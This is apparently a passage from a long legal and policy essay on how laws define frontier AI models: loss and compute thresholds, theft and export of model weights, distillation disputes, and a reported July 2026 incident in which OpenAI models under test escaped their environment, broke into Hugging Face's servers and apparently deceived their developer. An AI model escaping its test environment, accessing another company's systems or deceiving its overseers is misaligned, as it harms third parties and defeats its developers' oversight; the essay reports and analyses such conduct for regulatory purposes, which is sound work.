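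Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining. A legal limit based on loss would hardly have detected that progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but his main argument was that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 and scored 137. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly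 identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, a developer could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Compute is harder to fake this way because a developer who actually uses less of it usually gets a weaker model.

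Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who could not pretrain further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks used to train its models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) picks out another point from the reply, that laboratories could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research.

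His figures are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one. They also weaken the case for a limit more than the case for a European-style threshold, because a measure that picks out GPT-4.5 and misses o3 would direct a regulator to the wrong model if used as a threshold, but would stop the wrong model if used as a limit. Laws that count all training compute also avoid part of the third objection, because operations moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning still count.

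A shared limit on loss would also make it hard to compare laboratories. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a common text would fix this, but developers would have to keep that text out of their training data, and a regulator would have to trust them or run the test itself. A regulator also can't know the loss before the developer has trained the model, so a limit on loss would lack one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

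### Drift and bypass

The older laws in medicine, trade and gun control named things that stayed much the same. A tumor sample examined today is as much a specimen as one from 1988, and a frame is still part of a gun. Those laws lost coverage when somebody found a way to do the work without the thing. A compute threshold can also lose coverage while every developer keeps working as legislators expected, because the number in the statute is fixed while the capability that much compute can produce grows. Inflation erodes South Dakota's $100,000 sales threshold in a similar way, but only by a few percent a year. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by more than four-fifths in the same time.

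A compute threshold becomes under-inclusive as better algorithms let capable models fall below it, and over-inclusive as cheaper chips let more ordinary companies exceed it. Heim and Koessler therefore saw reasons both to lower a threshold over time and to raise it.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning estimated that 14 to 16 new models a year would use at least a tenth of that run's compute. But such a threshold would exempt a model once someone trained a much larger one, even though the first model would be as dangerous as before.

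Someone therefore has to keep revising the threshold. The Commission can do so with a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, but so far it has left the threshold at 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. This keeps the decision with elected lawmakers, but the threshold may be one or two rounds of algorithmic progress out of date.

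A company can also deliberately bypass a compute threshold by starting from a model that another company has trained. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute to modify that model than the EU's threshold for a new one and still be treated as only a customer.

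## Model weights, stolen source code and distillation

A company that wants to modify someone else's model needs a copy of its weights. If the developer keeps them private, the company would have to copy them without permission, and the developer would still have its files. American courts had to decide whether such copying counts as theft in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who took trading software from the bank Goldman Sachs in 2009.

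### A programmer's last day at Goldman Sachs

Aleynikov worked on Goldman's software for high-frequency trading, which places large numbers of trades in fractions of a second. A start-up called Teza offered him more than $1 million to help build a competing system. On his last day at Goldman, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany that Goldman had failed to block. He later flew to a meeting at Teza with parts of the code on a laptop and a flash drive, and FBI agents arrested him on his return. A jury convicted him under two federal statutes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

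In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, reversed both convictions. The National Stolen Property Act makes it a crime to move "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth $5,000 or more across state lines, knowing "the same" to have been stolen. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs reasoned that the thing must already be a good when the thief takes it. In *United States v. Bottone* (1966), the same court applied the statute to photocopies of a drug company's manufacturing instructions because the copies were paper. But it added that the statute would presumably not cover a formula that a thief memorized and wrote down only after crossing the border.

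Aleynikov had taken no paper, disc or drive from Goldman, and Goldman never lost the use of its code. Putting the code on a laptop later did not turn it into stolen goods. Prosecutors pointed out that Congress had added "transmit" to the statute in 1988, but the judges concluded that Congress did this to cover electronic transfers of money, which the statute lists separately from goods.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 does protect information, and it mentions downloading and uploading. But the section that prosecutors used covered only trade secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman never meant to sell or license its system, and its profits from the system depended on nobody else having it, so the court held that the system was not such a product. This reading gave the least protection to the software that a company guarded most closely.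 The limit was deliberate, since the House of Representatives had added it and a parallel section on spying for foreign governments lacks it. Judge Guido Calabresi accepted the result but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt conduct like Aleynikov's, and asked it to revisit the subject.

In December 2012, Congress passed the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, which replaced the disputed phrase with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. According to Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013), Senator Patrick Leahy, the bill's sponsor, explained that the new words would cover code like Goldman's. The new wording also suits AI developers much better, because a developer that keeps its weights private and sells answers is providing a service.

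The amendment did not change the stolen-property statute, so whether code was taken on paper still matters under that law. In 2013 the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a former Société Générale trader who had printed thousands of pages of his employer's code, according to Crowell's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013). Someone who steals the weights of a large model is unlikely to print them, so a conviction on the same basis is unlikely.

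### What New York counted as tangible

State prosecutors charged Aleynikov again in September 2012 under a 1967 New York law. It forbids making "a tangible reproduction or representation" of secret scientific material by writing, photographing, drawing or "mechanically or electronically reproducing or recording" it. The legislature had passed the law because of the *Bottone* photocopies, to ensure that photographing a secret blueprint was a crime even if the original stayed in place.

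A jury convicted Aleynikov in 2015, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because Aleynikov had never put the code on paper or anything else that a person could touch. A state appeals court restored the verdict, and New York's highest court agreed in 2018 in *People v. Aleynikov*. Judge Eugene Fahey wrote that the copy had to be tangible but the code itself did not. A file on a hard drive qualifies because it takes up space and physically changes the disk. Aleynikov argued that "tangible" meant touchable, but Fahey answered that ink on paper hardly passes that test any better than code does. On Fahey's reading, the word still excluded a copy that exists only in someone's memory.

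Aleynikov also argued that he had deprived Goldman of nothing. Fahey replied that under New York law a person can appropriate something by taking permanent control of it, even if the owner keeps it too.

Fahey saw no conflict with the federal decision because it concerned what the code was before Aleynikov copied it, while the state law concerned what Aleynikov made. Fahey also had to stretch the state law very little, since the legislators of 1967 had included the word "electronically". An employee who copied a developer's unreleased weights to an outside server would probably violate the New York statute too, if weights count as secret scientific material. Aleynikov had not disputed that the source code counted as such material.

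### Weights as an export item

American export rules first named model weights in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, created classification 4E091 for the "parameters" of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporters would have needed a license to send such weights anywhere. BIS would normally have refused one unless the recipient and its parent company had their headquarters in one of 18 listed places, such as Japan, Germany or the United States. Recipients in those places could have received weights without a license if they certified how they would use them and stored them securely enough.

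The classification also covered weights trained abroad on chips under American control, so the Shanghai laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia would probably have needed a license to download a large enough model it had trained there.

BIS did not control weights that a developer had published, in line with its general policy on published technology. It also left out any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, presumably because a foreign buyer could download the better model. The control therefore depended on what other developers published. If a Chinese laboratory published a stronger model, American developers could export their weaker ones freely.

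BIS never enforced any of this. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster, and formally removed 4E091 in November 2026 along with most of the rest. In its summary of the November rule, BIS said it was making the earlier decision official but gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights. The same rule introduced the license requirement for large chip rentals, so BIS now tries to control the chips that produce a model instead of its weights.

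Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's December post for the company, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so the classification would have missed them.

### One model, many files

Two American rules come closest to defining weights. The BIS rule used the word "parameters" and tied it to the amount of training. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, describes weights in much the same way.

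SB 53 also covers theft, but narrowly. Unauthorized access to, or removal of, a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government copied a developer's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause until somebody was hurt. Large developers must still publish how they protect their unreleased weights.

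Neither definition makes clear when a changed file still holds the same model. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 500 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights fill about one terabyte.

Somebody then fine-tunes the model with another 10^24 operations, which slightly changes many of its weights. The result is above BIS's threshold if it counts as the old model with a little more training, but far below it if it counts as a new model that took 10^24 operations. A control on theft or export only makes sense if it counts all the training, because otherwise a short round of fine-tuning would exempt any model.

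Compressing the model by storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the file to about 250 gigabytes. Few of the stored numbers then exactly match the originals, though the model may work nearly as well. Under a law that requires the stolen thing and the transported thing to be "the same", as the federal stolen-property statute does, a defendant could argue that they are not. BIS's wording would be less open to this argument, since the compressed numbers are still parameters for a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train.

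Developers can also merge models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. If two models each took 0.7 × 10^26 operations to train, one could argue that the merged model took 1.4 × 10^26 or that it had no training of its own.

A developer might keep half of the terabyte in Dublin and half in Singapore, and neither half would work alone. A rule covering only complete sets of weights would not apply to moving either half, and extending it to any parameter would make it apply to a single number. Federal gun law had a similar problem with kits of parts, but Congress had at least defined a weapon to include something that "may readily be converted" into one.

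### Buying the answers

A company that distills a model needs only the model's answers, not any copy of its weights file. The company's own training run produces new weights, which have different values and may be more or fewer in number than the originals. The developer's file has not moved. In this respect the company resembles the thief in *Bottone* who memorizes the formula, except that the company has paid for the answers.

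A company that distills a model copies only its answers, so a rule on copying or exporting the weights file does not apply. Under 4E091, a model that a company had distilled with 10^25 operations of its own would have been below the threshold, however much computation the original took to train. New York's law would require a reproduction of the secret material, but the developer sends answers to every customer.

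Lawmakers cannot sensibly ban distillation either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate training method, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

### The accusations of 2026

In that February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Reuters had seen a June letter in which Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a still larger campaign (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

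By September, Anthropic had accused seven laboratories in China of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for three laboratories. In an advisory on September 8, American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of the same practice, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot on September 30 of distilling its models on a wide scale.

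Alibaba had not answered the Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper published its article. In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a standard compression technique across the industry and described the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors. China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

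Tian is right about the technique, as Anthropic concedes, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The accusers' evidence has a different weakness, which is that a developer can see which accounts sent which requests but not how much the answers improved another developer's model. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how far Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. If the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 151 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run. Answers to well-chosen questions can teach a model far more per token than ordinary text, so the exchanges could still have mattered a great deal, but their number does not show whether they did.

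### Contracts, trade secrets and export rules

So far, developers have relied mainly on their contracts. Anthropic said that the February campaigns broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where customers may use Claude. A developer can close an account that breaks the terms without going to court. Suing is harder, because the customer may have given a false name and an American judgment is difficult to collect in China. Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them, and a laboratory that buys other people's conversations with a model may never have accepted the developer's terms. Martindale describes buying conversations as the hardest route to stop.

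Trade-secret law covers the theft of weights well, particularly since the 2012 amendment, but it is a poor fit for distillation. American law generally lets buyers study a product to find out how it works, and the answers a developer sends to customers are hardly secret. The developer's best argument would be that the laboratory distilling its model lied to get accounts, since misrepresentation is an improper way to acquire a secret. The developer would still have to identify a secret that the answers revealed. Copyright offers little protection for the answers, since American law protects only works with a human author.

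Export law has no classification for a model's answers, and BIS has long held that letting a foreign customer use a program on an American server is not an export. BIS could put an accused laboratory on its blacklist, which would limit the chips and other American goods it could buy. Chip controls affect distillation indirectly, because the laboratory still needs chips to train its own model. The September advisory warned companies about distillation but, as an advisory, created no offense.

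### Guarding the file or publishing it

Rules on files are weak against distillation, but that is a poor reason to drop them. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, can run the model without paying or being watched, and can try to train away its safeguards. The developer has no way to take the copy back. A company that distills the model gets only some of its abilities and has to keep sending requests, which the developer may notice and cut off.

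A developer can also guard a file of weights. Few people need access to the complete weights, and a large file is harder to move unnoticed. Aleynikov's two uploads came to about 18 megabytes. A terabyte of weights is more than 50,000 times larger and would be much harder to hide. A duty to protect the file is therefore a relatively small burden on a developer, and it guards against the worst case.

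Supporters of open publication answer that secrecy has drawbacks too. When a developer publishes its weights, outside researchers can examine the model without relying on the developer's word. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a small company does not have to worry that its only supplier will cut it off or raise prices. Restricting publication would also lead to the same kind of free-speech dispute that New Jersey's law on gun files has caused.

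These benefits are real, but publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

An exemption for published weights makes sense in a law that protects property, because owners may give away what they own, but it is harder to defend in a law meant to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could have published the most powerful model in the world without a license, but would have needed one to send the same weights privately to one customer in India.

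## Release and location: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An AI model can do harm while its developer is running it internally, before anyone outside the company has bought or downloaded it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. California already had a law on serious AI incidents, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report this one. The EU's AI Act probably did require a report, though partly because one of the models was already a product.

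### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether customer or partner data was involved, and had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. The company had been measuring how well the models could hack, so it had left off safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI later described the pre-release model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and has since deactivated it.

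### SB 53, condition by condition

California's duty to report covers only incidents involving a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI gave no training total for either model in its July statements. If both fell below the threshold, the company did not have to report the incident to California, however much damage the models caused. Officials do not seem to have relied on this point.

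According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the duty to report incidents covers frontier models whether or not the developer has deployed them. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to let the third party develop or evaluate it. OpenAI therefore never deployed the prototype. Deployment does matter for the transparency report that a developer must publish when it releases a new model.

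The legislature also clearly had internal use in mind. A large developer's safety plan must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state's system for reporting incidents must record whether internal use was involved.

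That leaves the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four alternatives.

| What happens | Harm the law requires | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or removes a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury, and no reported theft of OpenAI's weights |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The right kind of conduct, but no reported damage near that scale |
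| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

The July incident comes close to meeting the second alternative. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. The incident appears to fit both descriptions and falls short only in the scale of the harm.

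### Which condition left the incident out

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting rules as limited to certain incidents outside an evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, instead emphasizes that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which could suggest that the law did not cover the incident because the models were unreleased. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

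The text points to the harm requirements. Three of the four alternatives require death, injury or damage on a very large scale, and neither company reported any. Testing matters only to the fourth, which excludes deception that occurs during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply.

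The fourth alternative is therefore the weakest part of the state's position. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation describing conduct that OpenAI could reasonably regard as deceptive. Whether that conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and SB 53 lets the developer judge first. Members of the public may also file reports, but they rarely know what happens inside a lab.

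Unlike Congress's silence on airplanes, the gap in SB 53 was at least partly deliberate. According to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". A reasonable argument for this change is that a large AI company has many security incidents, most of them minor, and an emergency office that received a report on each could miss the important one. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem.

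But a rule that applies only after an injury gives the state little warning. One purpose of SB 53, according to its findings, is to give public authorities timely information about emerging risks. An escape that hurts nobody is unusually useful for that purpose, because the state can learn from it before a worse one happens.

### Wiener, OpenAI and the legislature

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after critics dismissed the risks it addressed as science fiction.

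The text of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, supports Wiener. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A model acting on its own in a way no user had requested could qualify, as could a critical failure of technical controls, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that entering one company's servers did not raise the risk of a disaster on that scale, and the bill would have applied only if its models met the compute and cost thresholds. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

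On August 21, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining those incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

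The word "could" would remove the harm requirement, and the rest of the definition fits the July incident closely, perhaps too closely. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's systems, and might not cover one that wiped another company's files without reading them.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive, Darren Kimura, who thinks smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the cost of such rules. OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost is a fair objection to required monitoring, but a weaker one to a duty to report break-ins, since writing a report costs little.

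The request arrived ten days before the legislative session ended. The legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, but the most prominent safety measures concerned auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a state framework for auditors and independent verification organizations. Neither bill depends on SB 53's definition of an incident, so neither settles what a developer must report if something like the July incident happens again.

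At an October hearing on SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once lawmakers returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Newsom, who leaves office in January, has told state agencies to develop safety recommendations. He plans an order that would let agencies prepare to carry out new AI laws before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

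### The same incident under the EU's AI Act

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. It notes that OpenAI told the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees large models, about the events. The conclusion seems right when checked against each of the Act's conditions, though both halves need some qualification.

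A leading OpenAI model almost certainly passes the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents, wherever the developer is based, if it has placed the model on the EU market, free or for payment.

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to meet this condition, because OpenAI contrasted it with the pre-release model and normally sells its main models in Europe. The pre-release model does not meet it, because OpenAI never supplied that model to anyone. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. This exemption covers work on the pre-release model, but less clearly covers a test of a model already on sale. It also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes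 an escape.

The Act's rule on outputs is of limited help here. It can cover a foreign company if people in the EU use what its AI system produces, even if the system runs elsewhere. But the rule applies to *systems*, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, while the incident duty at issue belongs to developers who place *models* on the market. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, also refer to output intended for use in the EU, and nobody at OpenAI intended the models' actions at Hugging Face. The victim's location probably makes no difference either, because the duty depends on placing a model on the market. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website, but attacking a computer in Germany does not amount to supplying a model there.

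The remaining condition is harm. A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nothing in the July disclosures falls into the first two categories. A breach of data-protection law is possible if the models reached Europeans' personal data, and Hugging Face had not yet ruled that out. The theft of credentials might count as harm to property.

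The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives a firmer basis for a report. Signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning of them. The code is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they comply with the Act. Herbosch's first conclusion is therefore sound for companies that have signed the code but more debatable for others.

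The second conclusion is easiest to test by removing GPT-5.6 Sol from the story. Suppose the prototype had entered Hugging Face's servers alone. The developer could then argue that it had no model on the market, that the test was exempt research, and that the incident duty never began. A regulator would have two answers:

- The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. If the prototype came from the same run as a product on sale in Europe, OpenAI had arguably already placed that model on the market.
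- The Act expects a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen during training. Some of its duties therefore begin before release, and the drafters may have wanted others to do so too.

The first answer is better, but it depends on a fact that only the developer knows. The second has to overcome an explicit exemption. A prototype from a new pretraining run, with no related model on the market, would most likely fall outside the duty. Herbosch is right to worry about this case, since a laboratory's newest model is often such a prototype.

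### A model that runs in one country and works in another

The word "deployment" is harder to apply when nobody sells the model. Suppose a San Francisco developer keeps a model on servers in Virginia, and forty engineers in its Dublin office use it all day to write software. They send requests and receive code, but the weights never leave Virginia. Britain could base its gambling law on where the customer is, but this model has no customers.

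Under SB 53, the developer has deployed nothing, because its own staff are not a third party. This is less certain if a separate Irish subsidiary employs the engineers, because SB 53 defines "affiliate" to add up a group's revenue but does not define "third party". Its definition of deployment doesn't mention place, so the location of the servers and engineers doesn't matter. A large enough developer must still assess internal use, whether or not it has deployed the model.

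The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, defined deployment more broadly. It covered *using* a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties, with an exception for what was reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate models. Under that definition, the Dublin engineers would be deploying the model if they used it to write billing software. If they used it to write code to train its successor, the developer would claim the exception.

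Under the AI Act, the question is whether the developer has supplied the model on the EU market, and staff use alone does not clearly count. But the Act's recitals treat a model as on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use in the EU. They exclude purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the billing software is essential to the company's service. The company is also a deployer of an AI system in Ireland, but that role brings much lighter duties than developing a model with systemic risk.

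Use by the same forty people is not deployment in California, is deployment under New York's first text, and falls somewhere in between in Europe. None of these wordings clearly covers the prototype in July, because California requires a third party, New York's first text made an exception for evaluation, and the EU exempts testing before release. Even a law that counted all internal use as deployment would have missed the incident if it had tied the duty to report to deployment and kept the usual exception for testing.

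### When duties should begin

A release date is easy to observe, and a rule that applies only at release doesn't burden research. Laboratories train many experimental models that they soon abandon, and a developer that had to publish a report on each would either run fewer experiments or write worse reports. Harm also usually comes from use. A released model may have millions of users, some of them malicious, whereas a model in a laboratory has a limited number of users whom the company can identify and cut off.

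There is also a safety argument for leaving tests unregulated. Regulators want developers to find out whether a model can hack, which may require switching off its safeguards. Heavy duties on every such test would penalize the companies that test most thoroughly. Publishing the results before release could also reveal weaknesses to attackers. SB 53 deals with this by sending some risk reports to the state confidentially instead of making them public. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener explained that these reports cover models used internally but not deployed.

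The objection to a release trigger is that developers now do much of their most advanced work with models that nobody else can use. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before it disclosed the break-in. A duty that starts at release would never have covered the prototype, however long OpenAI used it, because the company did not plan to release it. The prototype also ran with fewer safeguards than a customer's copy would have had, the reverse of what a release trigger assumes. Within weeks, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

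A company can also decide how much outsiders learn about internal use. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

Release is a sensible time to require a public description of a model, because that is when the public needs one. But a duty to report an escape should not depend on release, since the people affected may have no connection with the product. California's legislature recognized this and left deployment out of the duty to report, but it required a degree of harm that the July incident did not reach. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary need not mention the Hugging Face incident if the office's reading of the definition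 stands.

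## Ways to redraft a definition

California's legislature will have to change the law's wording if it wants developers to report an escape that injures nobody. The usual advice to drafters is to make a law *technology-neutral*, so that it does not depend on a particular machine or method. Lawyers disagree about what that advice means and how much it helps.

### What neutrality can mean

People who recommend technology neutrality use the term in several senses, as Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, sorted these senses into three groups, which Craig summarizes in *Technological Neutrality*. Some people mean that a law should regulate what people do and its effects, whatever tools they use. Others mean that a law should not favor one technology over another or hold back new ones. A third group means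 that a law should be drafted in words that will last.

Judges who agree on media neutrality can still disagree about how to apply it. In *Robertson v. Thomson* (2006), both sides of Canada's Supreme Court said they were respecting it, but they disagreed about whether a newspaper publisher could put freelancers' articles in an electronic database without their permission. Four judges thought the database was like a stack of old newspapers on a shelf, so the publisher's rights in the newspaper covered it. Five thought it broke the newspaper up into separate articles, which belonged to the writers.

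Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses a rule about cars to show why neutral drafting is difficult. A law requiring anti-lock brakes would exclude any other brake that works as well. A law requiring every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road would exclude a car that had poor brakes but was safe because it bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A rule general enough to treat every future car fairly would have to be something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which gives a manufacturer no guidance.

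She advises writing the law around the most general goal that still works in practice. Koops describes a similar trade-off between wording that lasts and wording that makes clear now what the law requires. He suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically.

Leaving out the names of technologies is not enough, because a law that names none may still be written with a particular one in mind, as Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*. The 1988 laboratory statute mentions no instrument, but its drafters plainly pictured a building with specimens in it.

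### Making legislators come back

The law professor Paul Ohm defended laws that name specific technologies in a 2010 article, *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*. He argued that the gaps in such laws are useful because they force legislators to return to the subject. If a law lets the police tap telephones and people switch to another way of communicating, the police have to ask for a new power, and legislators have to debate it. A neutral law would extend the old power without a debate.

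Lawmakers don't always return to update an old law. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 controls how American police get data from communications companies, and parts of it are decades out of date, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Its text lets police obtain emails without a warrant once they have been stored for more than 180 days, a rule from a time when few people kept old mail on a company's server. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to change this, but the Senate never voted on the bill. By contrast, Congress rewrote the trade-secret statute within a year of the ruling that freed Aleynikov.

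The difference is probably in who loses from the gap. Companies that own valuable code can get a senator's attention, and so can the police. Email users and patients whose tests an unlicensed company interprets are numerous but poorly organized. Ohm's argument is therefore strongest for laws that limit the government, which will ask for any power it lacks. It is weak for safety rules, because a company that falls outside the rule has no reason to ask for a better definition.

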